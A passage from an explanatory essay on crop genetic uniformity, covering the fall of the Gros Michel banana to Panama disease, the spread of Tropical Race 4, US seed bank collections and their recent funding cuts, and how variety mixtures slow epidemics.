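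Symptoms can take two to six months to appear after infection, which makes the disease very hard to contain. In a diseased plantation in Taiwan, 30 to 40% of the suckers that looked healthy were already infected. The fungus also travels in rivers and irrigation water, and in soil on boots, tools and vehicles. The plant pathologist Randy Ploetz writes in *Fusarium Wilt of Banana* (2015) that it usually stays in the ground for about twenty years, and that there are reports of forty. He doubts that dormant spores can last that long by themselves and thinks it more plausible that the fungus survives in the roots of weeds, which it infects without making them ill.

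The National Research Council observed that a new race of a soil fungus may stay in and around one field for decades if seed does not carry it. But banana planters grew new plants from living pieces of older ones, which carried the fungus to new land.

### Moving to fresh land

Joseph Bancroft, a doctor in Queensland, published the first description of the wilt in 1876. He recognised that healthy-looking suckers could carry the disease and advised growers to inspect them before planting. Planters in Costa Rica and Panama saw it in 1890. The American plant pathologist Erwin Smith isolated the fungus from diseased Cuban plants in 1910, and by 1919 E. W. Brandes had proved that it caused the wilt. The disease spread through Costa Rica and Suriname in the 1910s, and epidemics followed in Honduras and Guatemala in the 1920s and in Jamaica in the 1930s.

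United Fruit tried to control the disease with quarantines and by destroying sick plants. In 1916 it hired a researcher to survey soils in five countries for any property that held back the fungus, but the researcher found none. In 1923 a company scientist reported that twenty years of the usual methods had failed. Planters also took suckers only from healthy parts of a field, threw out any with discoloured tissue, and often washed and disinfected the rest, but they could not establish a plantation free of the fungus.

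The banana companies maintained their supply by moving to new land. They cleared forest, planted Gros Michel, and left when the disease made a plantation unprofitable. During the 1930s, when labour disputes and the Depression were also cutting into profits, United Fruit gave up entire divisions on the Atlantic side of Costa Rica and in Honduras. It opened others on the Pacific side of Central America and began to invest in Ecuador. Soluri estimates that the company abandoned at least 50,000 hectares in the Atlantic lowlands of Central America before 1960, equal to about 70% of all the land it had planted with bananas in 1926.

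According to Ploetz's *Panama Disease* (2005), the disease destroyed 30,000 hectares of bananas in the Ulúa Valley of Honduras between 1940 and 1960. Operations of 4,000 hectares in Suriname and 6,000 hectares around Quepos, Costa Rica, failed completely within a decade. Ploetz estimates that exporters lost about $400 million up to 1960, or at least $2.3 billion in 2000 dollars. Prices have roughly doubled since 2000, so by these estimates the banana epidemic cost exporters less over several decades than the corn blight cost in one summer. But Ploetz's estimate doesn't include the effects of unemployment and deserted villages.

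The people who lived on abandoned plantations bore much of that uncounted cost, because they lost the company's jobs and often its railway too. In 1927, squatters occupied a diseased plantation that the Standard Fruit Company had left near La Masica in Honduras. A petition with 108 names asked for permission to grow Lacatan there, a resistant banana of the Cavendish group. A letter to the country's president said they would gladly sell the fruit to the company if it could find a market.

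### Why the Cavendish came so late

The squatters' idea dated back to at least 1910, when an American researcher in Cuba recommended a Cavendish banana that farmers already grew and sold in Asia, Hawaii and the Canary Islands. That year United Fruit supplied another Cavendish type to Suriname. After small shipments reached the United States, the company told the Dutch colonial government that the fruit could not be sold because it did not keep and ripened unevenly. Exporters tried Lacatan in the 1920s, but a rot attacked its stalks and the fruit fell off in the ripening rooms.

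Breeding a resistant Gros Michel would have avoided the problem, and both the British government and United Fruit tried. The Trinidad breeders produced two promising hybrids, I.C.1 and I.C.2, which resisted the disease in six years of tests. I.C.1 handled and ripened much like a Gros Michel but sometimes contained seeds, while I.C.2 had smaller fruit, irregular bunches and a flavour that tasters considered inferior. United Fruit bred 14 seedless hybrids between 1925 and 1928 and rejected them all because the public would not have recognised them as bananas of the usual quality. In 1930 it closed the programme and moved its plant collection to Honduras.

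That decision was defensible at the time because the substitutes had failed in shops and the company owned nine times as much land as it had planted. The British, who had far less land to spare in the Caribbean, kept breeding. In 1933 the governor of Jamaica said that the Gros Michel was certain to be destroyed eventually, and that the island's industry depended on finding an immune variety that buyers would accept.

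Jamaica's solution came from a change in what buyers would accept, not from breeding. By 1947 Panama disease, Sigatoka disease and the wartime loss of shipping had cut the island's banana land from 77,000 hectares to 24,000. That year Britain's Ministry of Food, which then controlled all the country's banana imports, agreed to accept Lacatan, the variety that Americans had refused in the 1920s. By 1953 Jamaica's banana land had grown back to 40,000 hectares. Two British researchers remarked in 1951 that even I.C.2 would probably sell now that standards had fallen.

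Exporters to the United States took longer. They had built their business on fruit that could stand rough handling, and their customers could turn to a rival if the quality dropped. By the 1950s most of the best banana soil carried the fungus and clean land was scarce, so they had little choice but to switch. The Cavendish needed gentler handling at every stage. Workers had to move bunches from the field on overhead cables, cut them into smaller clusters, wash off the sap that would stain the skin, spray the fruit with fungicide and pack it in boxes. The companies completed the switch in the 1960s, half a century after the first recommendation.

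Cavendish plants yield up to 60 tonnes a hectare on modern plantations, according to Visualizing the Americas' *Alternatives to “Free Trade” Bananas*, which lists this productivity and disease resistance as reasons for the change. Boxing at the plantation only began in the 1950s, so it is hard to know how much sooner exporters could have made a profit on Cavendish bananas. But by 1947 sales in Britain had shown that people would eat them.

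### What collapsed and what replaced it

The Gros Michel still exists, although popular accounts sometimes imply that it died out. It is just no longer the standard export banana. *Genetic Diversity of Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense*, a 2020 survey of seven provinces in coastal Ecuador, found Fusarium wilt only in Gros Michel plants, so farmers there must still have been growing the variety. Farmers who mix several kinds of banana with other crops usually have moderate losses, whereas the disease tends to destroy large stands of one susceptible variety. The banana trade also survived, because it switched to a different clone.

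Cavendish bananas grew for decades in soils where Panama disease had killed the Gros Michel. Since the disease was no longer a problem for exporters, they largely stopped funding research on it and turned to leaf diseases. But the Cavendish varieties are closely related clones, so the trade still depended on a narrow genetic base. That dependence spread as farmers began growing Cavendish bananas for local markets too, and Ploetz estimates that they now supply about 45% of the world's bananas.

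Early outbreaks suggested that the Cavendish's resistance had limits. Cavendish plants had succumbed to the wilt in the Canary Islands in the 1920s, South Africa in the 1940s and Australia in the 1950s, according to Stellenbosch University's *brief history of banana fusarium wilt*. Plant pathologists thought cold winters outside the tropics had weakened the plants. When a few more fell ill in Queensland in 1976, growers blamed waterlogged clay. Duvick had explained the damaged corn in the Philippines in much the same way. The cold-winter explanation was largely correct for the strains in those places, but it also made it easier to believe that the tropical plantations were safe.

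When Robert Stover warned in 1986 that a tropical race of the fungus could devastate the Cavendish and with it the whole export industry, such a race already existed. Stover had studied the disease for United Fruit since the 1950s.

### Tropical Race 4

Tropical Race 4 (TR4) attacks healthy Cavendish plants in good soil and warm weather. It probably evolved alongside bananas in Southeast Asia. Wilt broke out among Taiwan's Cavendish plants in the late 1960s, but researchers did not identify TR4 as the cause until 1994. By then it was also destroying new plantations that companies had set up in Sumatra and mainland Malaysia to supply Japan and the Middle East. The fungus may already have been in those places when exporters brought in the susceptible crop.

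The fungus is genetically almost as uniform as its host. Ordonez and colleagues compared the DNA of TR4 from Jordan, Lebanon, Pakistan and the Philippines with a reference strain, and found differences at only about 0.01% of positions. They concluded that a single clone had spread between continents. *New Geographical Insights of the Latest Expansion of Fusarium oxysporum f.sp. cubense* (2018) later distinguished three branches of this clone, from the Mekong region, the Indian subcontinent and the Middle East.

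For decades the Americas escaped. TR4 appeared in northern Colombia in 2019 and in the Piura region of Peru in 2021, and then in Venezuela, as *Toward Marker-Assisted Selection in Breeding for Fusarium Wilt* (2024) records. In September 2025 it reached Ecuador, which had supplied about 30% of the world's banana exports in 2011. The Ecuadorian newspaper Diario Correo dates the first case to that month, in the southern province of El Oro. By late 2026 the places with confirmed outbreaks included:

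- in Asia, Taiwan, China, the Philippines, Indonesia, Malaysia, Laos, Myanmar, Vietnam and Pakistan;
- in the Middle East and Africa, Jordan, Lebanon, Oman and Mozambique;
- Australia;
- in South America, Colombia, Peru, Venezuela and Ecuador.

Ecuador's plant health agency, Agrocalidad, confirmed a second case of TR4 in El Oro in July 2026 and activated a national contingency plan (Espinoza Gutiérrez, 2026, *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*). Growers feared that the El Niño weather pattern would help the fungus spread and asked for stronger precautions before it arrived (ABC Color, 2026, *Bananeros de Ecuador piden reforzar medidas contra plaga Fusarium*). The agency tightened controls on the southern border and around the outbreaks (Pacheco Pazmiño, 2026, *Ecuador refuerza controles contra el Fusarium tras segundo brote confirmado*). The specialist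 Freddy Magdama still saw failures in the containment, which he said should be a technical matter and not a political one (Zumba, 2026, *Freddy Magdama*).

A year after the first case, Ecuador reported 96.75% compliance on the farms it was monitoring, and both outbreaks remained under watch (Agualongo Cruz, 2026, *A un año del Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%*). This is encouraging, but infected plants can look healthy for months, so it is too early to say that containment has worked.

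TR4 arrived near Darwin, Australia, in 1997 and ended the Northern Territory's Cavendish industry. When it appeared in 2015 on a farm near Tully, in the country's main banana region, the authorities had every banana plant on the farm destroyed. Four years later the fungus had spread only to two adjacent properties, so containment had slowed it but not eliminated it.

### The search for a resistant banana

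The Cavendish was already growing in commercial plantations and botanical gardens when exporters needed to replace the Gros Michel. Breeders have found no comparable replacement for the Cavendish, and the trade can't return to the Gros Michel because it is also susceptible to TR4. In 1988 a Honduran research foundation finished FHIA-17, a hybrid that was close to the Gros Michel but resisted the old Panama disease, according to FreshFruitPortal's *Honduras forging a disease resistant banana future*. By then the trade had relied on the Cavendish for two decades. FHIA-17 was later rated very or extremely susceptible to TR4 in field trials.

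Other hybrids from the same foundation do resist TR4, and small farmers in Africa and Cuba grow some of the foundation's bananas, but the hybrids have not met export standards. In one comparison, two dessert hybrids were less sweet than Cavendish bananas and had less pulp relative to peel, and consumers liked them less. Taiwanese researchers instead raised many Cavendish plants from tissue culture, which occasionally produces mutants, and kept those that survived in infested fields. These plants are only partly resistant, so growers can usually harvest no more than two crop cycles from them on infested land. The fruit's shape also makes it awkward to export.

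Genetic modification gets around the sterility that hampers ordinary breeding, because a laboratory can add a gene directly to the Cavendish. In 2024 Australian regulators approved a modified line, QCAV-4, which carries a resistance gene from a wild banana. Unlike the hybrids, it is still a Cavendish, so existing packing plants and ships could handle it. But shoppers and importing countries would have to accept a genetically modified fruit. If exporters planted QCAV-4 everywhere, they would also depend on a single clone again, with much of its protection coming from one added gene. It would be more useful as one of several resistant bananas than as the only export variety.

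### How the banana case differs from corn

Unlike the corn blight, the decline of the Gros Michel after 1910 does not support the claim that a shared component can hide an unknown weakness, because the companies then knew about both the disease and a resistant alternative. The plantations also did not fail together, as the cornfields did in 1970. Race 1 moved through soil, water and planting material rather than on the wind like race T, and it took more than half a century to drive the Gros Michel out of the export trade.

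The epidemic spread slowly enough that banana companies could put off replacing the Gros Michel. A company that lost one plantation could open another, and in most years moving must have looked cheaper than rebuilding the trade around a more delicate fruit. The cost of changing rose as exporters invested more in ships, railways and customers suited to the Gros Michel. Corn seed companies faced a simpler choice, because going back to normal cytoplasm gave them nearly the same product.

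United Fruit had Cavendish plants in its collection in Honduras, but these were not an adequate reserve without a product it could ship and sell. Jamaica began to recover within six years once a buyer agreed to take Lacatan. A modest Cavendish trade in the 1930s, even at a loss, would have given exporters practice in packing the fruit and customers time to get used to it. Exporters might then have switched before they ran out of clean land.

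## Seed banks and vulnerability assessments after 1970

United Fruit kept its own plant collection as a reserve against Panama disease. After the corn blight, American scientists called for national reserves and a way to predict which crops were most likely to need them.

### The 1972 study

The National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee to find out whether other crops were as exposed as corn had been. Its report, *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*, tallied the varieties of each crop that US farmers grew in 1969 and the share of the land under the leading ones. The National Research Council reprinted the figures in 1993, among them these:

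| Crop | Leading varieties | Share of the crop's land |
|---|---|---|
| Peas | 2 | 96% |
| Peanuts | 9 | 95% |
| Potatoes | 4 | 72% |
| Corn | 6 inbred lines | 71% |
| Rice | 4 | 65% |
| Dry beans | 2 | 60% |
| Soybeans | 6 | 56% |
| Wheat | 9 | 50% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the committee counted a different number of leading varieties for each crop, and the corn row counts the parents of hybrids. Still, the total number of varieties was a poor measure of the diversity in the fields. Farmers grew 269 varieties of wheat, but nine of them covered half the wheat land.

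A tally like this would not have exposed the weakness in corn, which lay in the cytoplasm. If sixty lines, all with Texas cytoplasm, had shared the land equally, corn would have looked much safer in the tally but been just as vulnerable.

The committee concluded that US crops were genetically vulnerable. *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* (1984), by the Pioneer breeder Don Duvick, reviews its three recommendations. The committee wanted a larger number of widely grown varieties in each crop. It asked breeders to make both their new varieties and their breeding stocks more diverse. It also urged the government to collect, store and describe more of the world's seed, because old varieties were disappearing quickly.

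### Collections, a treaty and an Arctic vault

Governments acted most on the third recommendation. The United States already kept seed at stations such as Ames, Iowa, whose regional project dates from 1948. Its National Plant Germplasm System now has 22 gene bank units and holds about 620,000 accessions (separately catalogued samples) of germplasm, which is seed or other living material that breeders can use. A 1990 law requires the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to supply them free, and the system sends out about 200,000 samples a year, according to USDA's *CGC Chairs Meeting* (2026).

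A laboratory in Fort Collins, Colorado, keeps second copies of about 80% of the accessions. Its staff dry the seed, test whether it germinates, seal it in foil and freeze it at −18°C or in the vapour of liquid nitrogen. They test it again every 10 to 20 years, because freezing slows the death of seed but doesn't prevent it.

Crops that growers raise from cuttings or shoots are harder to back up. Seed from an apple tree, for example, does not reproduce the parent variety. Stored seed cannot back up the living trees that make up about 7% of the system's collections, including more than 2,000 at Riverside, California. In 2025 Fort Collins held frozen buds or shoot tips for fewer than a quarter of the system's 28,800 clonal accessions. The collections are therefore weakest for clonal crops such as the Gros Michel banana.

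The system also has a committee of breeders, plant pathologists and curators for each important crop, which advises on the collection and writes a statement of the crop's vulnerability. When USDA asked these committees for assessments in 1988, several were alarmed. Two varieties made up more than half of the US apple crop, one variety supplied three-quarters of the sweet potatoes, and the whole tart cherry industry relied on one old variety, Montmorency.

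Other countries were building collections too. In 1974 the CGIAR, a group of international agricultural research centres, set up the International Board for Plant Genetic Resources to organise collecting and help countries store what they found. A dispute over ownership followed, because many of the most useful samples came from poor countries and many of the companies that profited from them were in rich ones. In 2001, members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted a plant treaty as a compromise. It lets breeders obtain samples of many food crops on standard terms and requires some sellers of the resulting varieties to pay into a common fund. The United States joined in 2017.

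Norway opened the Svalbard Global Seed Vault inside an Arctic mountain in 2008 to store backup copies of gene banks' seeds. Only the gene bank that deposited a box can take it back. Norway's Ministry of Agriculture and Food, in *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026), counted 1,401,285 samples in June 2026. Xinhua reported in *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) that about 16,000 more arrived from 21 gene banks in October, including Ukraine's first deposit since the Russian invasion of 2022. According to Masud (2026), in *Inside Svalbard*, the vault holds 40 to 50% of the world's unique crop seed collections. The US system has sent 156,950 samples, about a quarter of its holdings, and made its last deposit in September 2023.

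The first withdrawal from the Svalbard vault came in 2015, after the Syrian civil war had made it impossible for the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas to run its main gene bank near Aleppo normally. The centre took back about 38,000 samples, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco to rebuild its collection, and later sent fresh duplicates to Svalbard. This was a good test of whether the vault can replace a lost collection, which is its purpose, but not of whether stored seed can stop an epidemic. A breeder facing a new disease needs to find a plant that resists it, and keeping seed sealed in a vault does not help with that search.

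### Money and staff in 2025 and 2026

The American collections have kept growing while their funding has shrunk. Mural's *Minutes of RTAC NC-7 meeting* (2025) reports that spending on the system, adjusted for inflation, had fallen steadily since 1999, to about $54.5 million a year in 2025, or about $88 per accession. The shortage is most evident in regeneration, which means growing old samples to get fresh seed. Some sites have backlogs of 30 to 90 years, and seed that dies before it is regenerated is lost permanently if nobody else has it.

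Staff cuts made this worse. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed Neha Kothari, the system's national leader, whom USDA had hired in October 2024 to improve gene bank management. Science's *U.S. gene banks, key to new crops, hobbled by Trump job cuts* (2025) reported that the administration reversed the decision within weeks. The administration also dismissed about 30 of Kothari's staff and later reinstated several. By June 2025 four of the five technical posts on the system's public database were empty, mostly because people had accepted offers to leave.

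In January 2026, three of the six posts at the national small-grains collection were vacant, including the curator's. The collection has more than 150,000 accessions of wheat, barley, rice and related crops. The previous curator had retired two years earlier and was still doing the job half-time as a contractor. Officials were drawing up a list of about 33 critical vacancies across the country (Baldwin, *Barley Crop Germplasm Committee Meeting Summary*, 2026).

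USDA has also been moving its research sites. Its budget proposal for 2026 would have closed the soybean collection and the maize genetics stock centre in Urbana, Illinois, and shifted their work to other laboratories (DTN, 2025). *Congress Urged to Review USDA Collection Relocation* (Martin, 2026) reports that scientific societies asked Congress in July 2026 to hold hearings before any such move. The societies pointed out that a collection also depends on the specialists who know it.

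A month later USDA told the Senate that it was closing its large research centre at Beltsville, Maryland, and would spend $12 million of the money it had set aside there to design a central seed distribution centre in Ames (USDA, 2026). The closure does not threaten the seed, because the gene banks are elsewhere. But Beltsville houses the laboratory that runs the database and coordinates exchange between the sites, and Guarino (2026) notes in *The NPGS after Beltsville* that USDA has not explained what will happen to it.

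In October 2026 USDA announced $180 million over two years to sequence the DNA of the whole collection (Daily (2026), in *USDA bolsters crop sequencing research with $180m initiative*). That is more than three times what the system spends in a year. Sequences can reveal duplicates and samples that carry known resistance genes, which should save a lot of searching. But sequencing does not keep seed alive, so the money would be poorly spent if the regeneration backlog did not shrink.

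### From a stored sample to a variety in the field

Suppose a new disease appears and no variety on the market resists it. Breeders have to take a stored sample through five stages before a farmer can plant anything useful:

1. **Description.** Curators record where a sample came from and what the plant is like, such as its height, when it flowers and which diseases it resists.
2. **Screening.** Researchers expose promising samples to the disease and keep those that stay healthy.
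3. **Prebreeding.** Breeders cross a resistant plant with a modern one, then cross the offspring with the modern parent again and again, each time keeping only plants that still resist the disease.
4. **Crossing and trials.** Other breeders cross the improved material into their own lines and test the results for yield over several seasons.
5. **Multiplication.** Seed companies grow enough seed to sell.

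Prebreeding is necessary because an old or wild plant brings many unwanted genes along with the useful one. It may fall over, ripen late or yield half as much. It can also be hard to test. Many tropical kinds of corn flower at the wrong time under the long summer days of the Corn Belt, so breeders there can hardly tell whether they are any good.

The first stage determines how much work the second will be. The National Research Council found that breeders who used gene banks complained most often about missing or unreliable descriptions. Without a record of which samples came from, say, humid places where the disease is common, a breeder has to screen large numbers more or less blindly. Understandably, many prefer to cross one good modern line with another.

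In Duvick's 1981 survey of American breeding programmes, 65% of the 101 programme leaders who answered said they used gene banks and 24% said they rarely did. Only 45% of corn breeders gave an unqualified yes. Fewer than half of all respondents were fully satisfied with the collections. Respondents wanted more collecting, better storage and fuller descriptions of traits that matter on a farm. By the late 1980s, less than 1% of US hybrid corn had any ancestry from outside North America.

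Poor descriptions only partly explain why some breeders seldom use the gene bank. They may also have found what they needed in the lines they were already using. To Duvick's surprise, breeders of all five crops in the survey named their existing high-yielding lines as one of their main sources of resistance to pests. When a corn disease called sorghum downy mildew reached southern Texas, several ordinary Corn Belt lines resisted it. Six lines from Caribbean, Mexican and Central American corn were all susceptible, though one might have expected them to be more resistant.

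The Crop Science Society of America and its sister societies argue that US seed banks are working collections that breeders use all the time, not stores for a distant catastrophe (ASA, CSSA, and SSSA, 2025). For example, one stored cotton sample helped Californian growers fight a wilt that was causing heavy losses.

Luigi Guarino, who has written about crop diversity for many years, doubts that better data will be enough to get gene bank collections used more. In *Missing use, or missing middle?* (Guarino, 2026) he lists nine remedies that gene banks have tried, from fuller descriptions to sequencing and machine learning, and notes that people still complain the collections are underused. He thinks the problem is that nobody is responsible for the whole path from a farmer's problem to a new variety. He proposes a broker who would start from the farmer's problem, search every collection and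 make sure that someone does each of the later steps.

The barley committee's experience supports him. USDA has cut its own breeding programmes, which the committee believes has weakened the old way of turning stored seed into finished varieties. Public breeders have to divide their time between early material and varieties for sale, while private breeders want material that already yields well. The work between storing seed and finishing a variety is slow and unprofitable, so gene banks and seed companies can each leave it to the other.

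Farmers can do some of the screening themselves. In a Kenyan trial, they looked over 2,041 sorghum samples from the national gene bank, picked out 393 and then chose 46 to save and test further (Guarino, *From preserving options to exercising options*, 2026). This is a cheap way to find plants that suit local conditions, but it would not reveal resistance to a disease that has not yet arrived.

### The dry bean prediction

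Dry beans are the only crop for which anyone predicted an epidemic with any precision. The 1972 study warned that much of the US crop depended on "a dangerously small germplasm base". Two market classes, the Michigan navy bean and the pinto bean, accounted for 60% of the crop's roughly 600,000 hectares.

Adams, a member of the study team, later measured the danger for beans. He used 36 chemical and agronomic traits to calculate how similar each pair of bean varieties was, then combined these similarities with the area planted with each variety to get a homogeneity index for every bean-growing state. He assumed that where the beans were more alike, a pathogen would adapt to them faster and then spread faster.

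A simple index of this type, not necessarily the one Adams used, shows why both kinds of data matter. It is the average similarity of two fields chosen at random. If *n* varieties share the land equally and any two of them have similarity *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the index is 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*s*. The first term is the chance that both fields have the same variety. Ten varieties with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.91 and two with a similarity of 0.2 score 0.6, so by this measure a region with two very different beans is better protected than one with ten near-copies.

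In 1977 Adams reported that pinto beans faced a higher risk of an epidemic than any other class of bean, and that Colorado and Wyoming were the most exposed states. Bean rust, a fungus, struck the pinto fields there in 1981 and 1982. Farmers lost 25 to 50% of their yield, and the damage in 1982 alone was between $15 million and $20 million.

Adams had named the class of bean and the places, but he could not have named the disease or the year because his index measured general similarity, not resistance to rust. Such an index can indicate where an epidemic would do the most harm, but it does not measure what would cause one. The National Research Council called the case unique, which is a reason for caution as well as praise, since one success does not show how often a high score would be a false alarm.

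Despite the prediction, most pinto growers kept planting susceptible varieties until the rust arrived. Even after another, lighter outbreak in 1987, susceptible varieties covered 40% of the pinto land in Colorado and the neighbouring parts of Nebraska and Kansas. Indian farmers likewise went on sowing vast areas with Sonalika, a wheat that officials had taken off the recommended list because it was susceptible to leaf rust. They liked it because it ripened early, had grain of a good colour and fitted between other crops. Farmers can easily give a variety's susceptibility less weight than the advantages they see every year, because it matters only in years when the disease is bad.

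The losses prompted action that the warning had not. In 1983 USDA let one of its plant pathologists concentrate on bean rust. Researchers identified 70 races of the fungus and tested 1,118 stored bean samples against it, and breeders released two pinto lines that resisted 33 of the races. They gave much of the credit to samples from Latin America, which an international research centre in Colombia had already screened. By the early 1990s farmers were growing several different pinto varieties. The gene bank helped, but only after the epidemic, when somebody had the job of searching it.

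### More varieties, the same ancestors

The first comparison with 1970 looked encouraging for the larger crops. Duvick found that the six leading inbred lines of corn had fallen from 71% of hybrid land to 43% by 1980. The share for the six leading varieties fell from 68% to 38% in cotton and from 56% to 42% in soybeans. The figure for wheat fell only slightly, from 41% to 38%.

Other researchers asked how closely the new varieties were related. Zuber found that the breeding stock for US corn hardly changed between 1970 and 1975. Breeders then replaced many lines, but two old sources, Iowa Stiff Stalk Synthetic and Lancaster Sure Crop, still dominated. B73 replaced B37, the most popular line of 1970, but both came from the Stiff Stalk population. Smith compared 138 commercial hybrids from 1986 with those from 1981, using enzyme variants as a rough sample of their genes, and found no change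 in the level of diversity. Farmers were growing 429 wheat varieties by 1984, up from 263 in 1969, but the pedigrees of some 400 winter wheats went back to only 74 ancestors, and most of their genes came from a few varieties that predated 1919.

These findings are compatible. Farmers had come to rely less on the same six lines, but the replacements were often closely related to the old ones. Neither measure is enough to determine how vulnerable the crop was. Smith's comparison covered only five years, while a successful corn hybrid usually stayed in use for seven. Close relatives can also differ in the one gene that matters for disease resistance, as the downy mildew case shows. On balance, the doubts Smith and Zuber raise about whether the breeding stock had broadened outweigh the support from Duvick's percentages.

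Sunflower breeders worldwide still made hybrid seed with a single source of male-sterile cytoplasm, the feature that had failed in corn. Hybrid rice in China also depended on one such cytoplasm, and the area planted with it grew from 5 million hectares in 1979 to 15 million in 1990. Nobody had found a weakness in the rice cytoplasm, but American breeders could have said the same of the Texas type in corn before 1970.

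Genetic uniformity in crops has become harder to measure. By 1993 USDA had stopped recording how much land each variety covered, so nobody could repeat the 1972 tally. Seed companies keep their sales figures secret. The barley committee's official vulnerability statement dates from 2004, and its members were still revising the replacement in January 2026. The sequencing programme will measure the diversity in the collections very precisely, but it cannot measure the diversity in the fields without planting data.

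### Duvick's four defences

Duvick accepted that farmers would keep planting a few closely related varieties because those were the profitable ones, but he did not think this made disaster inevitable. He thought the critics were considering only the diversity within a single season's fields, and that American farming had four other kinds.

The first was turnover. By 1980 new varieties had replaced nearly all the leaders of 1970. The cotton variety Deltapine 16, for example, fell from 26% of cotton land to 1%. With turnover, farmers may replace a variety before a pathogen has finished adapting to it. But this works only if the new variety differs in the trait that the pathogen or pest exploits. Corn hybrids were turning over before 1970 too, but breeders put each new one into Texas cytoplasm. In Asia, rice breeders released a series of varieties to resist an insect, the brown planthopper,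 each time adding a new resistance gene to much the same plant, and the insect overcame each variety in turn.

The second was early warning. Breeders and pathologists around the world report new diseases to one another, so that a breeder in Iowa can begin looking for resistance before a disease arrives. The reports from the Philippines in the early 1960s were such a warning, but they did no good because the Americans who followed them up tested the wrong race of the fungus.

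The third defence was the reserve, which Duvick described in layers. The top layer consisted of varieties already for sale but not widely planted, including most of the 454 corn hybrids on the market in 1980. The next consisted of 7,642 corn hybrids and lines in advanced trials, followed by tens of thousands in earlier trials and finally the gene banks. Deeper layers are more diverse but take longer to use. This is a more practical idea of a reserve than the vault in Svalbard, because material in the upper layers can be used after little more than seed multiplication.

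Duvick's arithmetic, however, makes the reserve look slightly more protective than it is. He reckoned that crossing 500 inbred lines of corn with another 500 would give 124,750 different hybrids. The correct number is 250,000 (his figure is the number of pairs within one set of 500), but with either total, if none of the thousand parents carries resistance to a new disease, crossing them will not usually create it.

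His last defence was rapid deployment, which he called "transportable genetic diversity". In the spring of 1981 rain kept farmers in southern Ohio and Indiana out of their fields until it was too late to plant their usual corn. Seed companies sent down quick-ripening hybrids from further north, and the farmers got a crop before the frost. There was enough of this seed, and lorries could deliver it in time. In the spring after the blight, corn seed with normal cytoplasm existed, but there was not enough of it and it could not be delivered in time.

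The breeders were fairly confident. In Duvick's survey, 10% called genetic vulnerability a serious problem in their crop, 46% thought it was not serious, and the rest had some concern. They were judging their own work, and breeders in public institutions worried more than those in companies. Duvick worked for a company, but he thought the margin of safety was too small and called the government's stinginess towards the seed collections inexcusable.

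All four defences rely on a rich country's seed industry. The National Research Council doubted that poorer countries could respond to an epidemic as fast as American corn breeders had between 1970 and 1972, because many had few breeders and little capacity to multiply seed. Pests also breed all year in warm climates. South Korea had planted 76% of its rice land with new high-yielding varieties by 1978. The next year, a cool season and an epidemic of rice blast, a fungal disease, damaged the new varieties more than the traditional ones. By 1988 the new varieties covered 20% of the land. Korean farmers still had their older varieties to return to, though these produced smaller harvests.

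## Growing different resistances side by side

The reserves that Duvick described help only after a disease has appeared. Farmers can also plant several resistances at once, often from genes that breeders found in seed banks, so that part of the crop is already safe when a new race arrives. The simplest way is a variety mixture, in which varieties with different resistances grow in one field. The last of the five claims is that such diversity reduces losses at an acceptable cost. Plant pathologists have tested this claim for decades.

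### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose each infected plant in a uniform field infects eight others. Starting from one plant, the fifth cycle of infection produces 8⁵ = 32,768 new cases. Now suppose only a quarter of the plants are susceptible and the rest are immune. An infected plant releases as many spores as before, but three-quarters of those that would have caused an infection land on immune plants. Each infected plant therefore infects two others, and the fifth cycle produces 2⁵ = 32 new cases. If only a tenth of the plants are susceptible, each infected plant infects 0.8 others on average and the epidemic dies out.

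In general, if an infected plant would infect *R* others in a uniform field and a share *p* of the plants is susceptible, cycle *n* produces (*pR*)ⁿ cases. The disease declines whenever *p* is below 1/*R*, which is one-eighth in this example. The benefit compounds with every cycle. According to *Use of Multiline Cultivars and Cultivar Mixtures for Disease Management* (Mundt, 2002), a field where half the plants are susceptible has half as much disease as a uniform field after one cycle, a quarter as much after two and an eighth as much after three.

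Farmers rarely have a variety that is immune to everything; each variety usually resists some races and not others. If a field has equal shares of four varieties, each susceptible to a different race, and one plant of each is infected, four small epidemics follow, and the fifth cycle produces 4 × 32 = 128 cases. In a uniform field, four infected plants would have led to 131,072. But a race that could attack all four varieties would spread as if the field were uniform.

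Resistant plants in a mixture also catch spores travelling between susceptible ones. A race that fails to infect a plant can still trigger its defences, which then protect it against a race that could have infected it. *Management of disease resistance diversity of cultivars of a species* (2004) lists both mechanisms. In one field study of wheat that Mundt cites, these defences accounted for about 30% of the reduction in yellow rust.

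Mixing can also slow the selection of new races. If a resistance gene is planted on only a quarter of the land, a mutant that can defeat it has fewer plants to infect than if the gene were planted everywhere. A pathogen that attacks several varieties may also be worse at attacking each one. Researchers collected barley mildew that could infect two varieties, Hassan and Wing, some from single-variety fields and some from mixtures. Mildew from single-variety fields infected the variety grown there best, while mildew from the mixtures was less efficient on both.

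### When dilution fails

The calculation assumes that spores land on plants at random, that all of them come from inside the field, and that they never run out of healthy leaves. If the varieties grow in clumps and half of the successful spores stay within their own clump, each infected plant in the quarter-susceptible field infects five others (4 + 4 × 0.25) instead of two, and the fifth cycle produces 3,125 cases. Mixing also helps less when an infection keeps spreading across the leaf where it started, because neighbouring plants don't affect that spread. Under controlled conditions, wheat mixtures reduced leaf rust, which makes small spots of fixed size, about twice as much as yellow rust, whose spots expand.

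Spores from outside can also overwhelm a mixture. Suppose they cause 100 new infections per cycle in the field where each infected plant infects 0.8 others. The epidemic then levels off at 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500 cases per cycle instead of dying out. Potato mixtures had little visible effect on late blight in a part of Ecuador where farmers grow potatoes all year, but a larger effect at a site further from commercial fields.

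A severe epidemic reduces the advantage of a mixture because the uniform field runs out of healthy tissue and disease levels in the mixture catch up. In one trial of wheat with 40% susceptible plants, a calculation based on simple dilution predicted 75% less stem rust. A model that allowed for the limited supply of healthy tissue predicted 26% less, close to what the researchers observed.

Finally, the varieties have to differ in their resistance to the disease in question. Most of the corn hybrids of 1970 did not, but the plants in the blends that seed companies sold in 1971 did, even though they might have differed in little except their cytoplasm.

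### Rice in Yunnan

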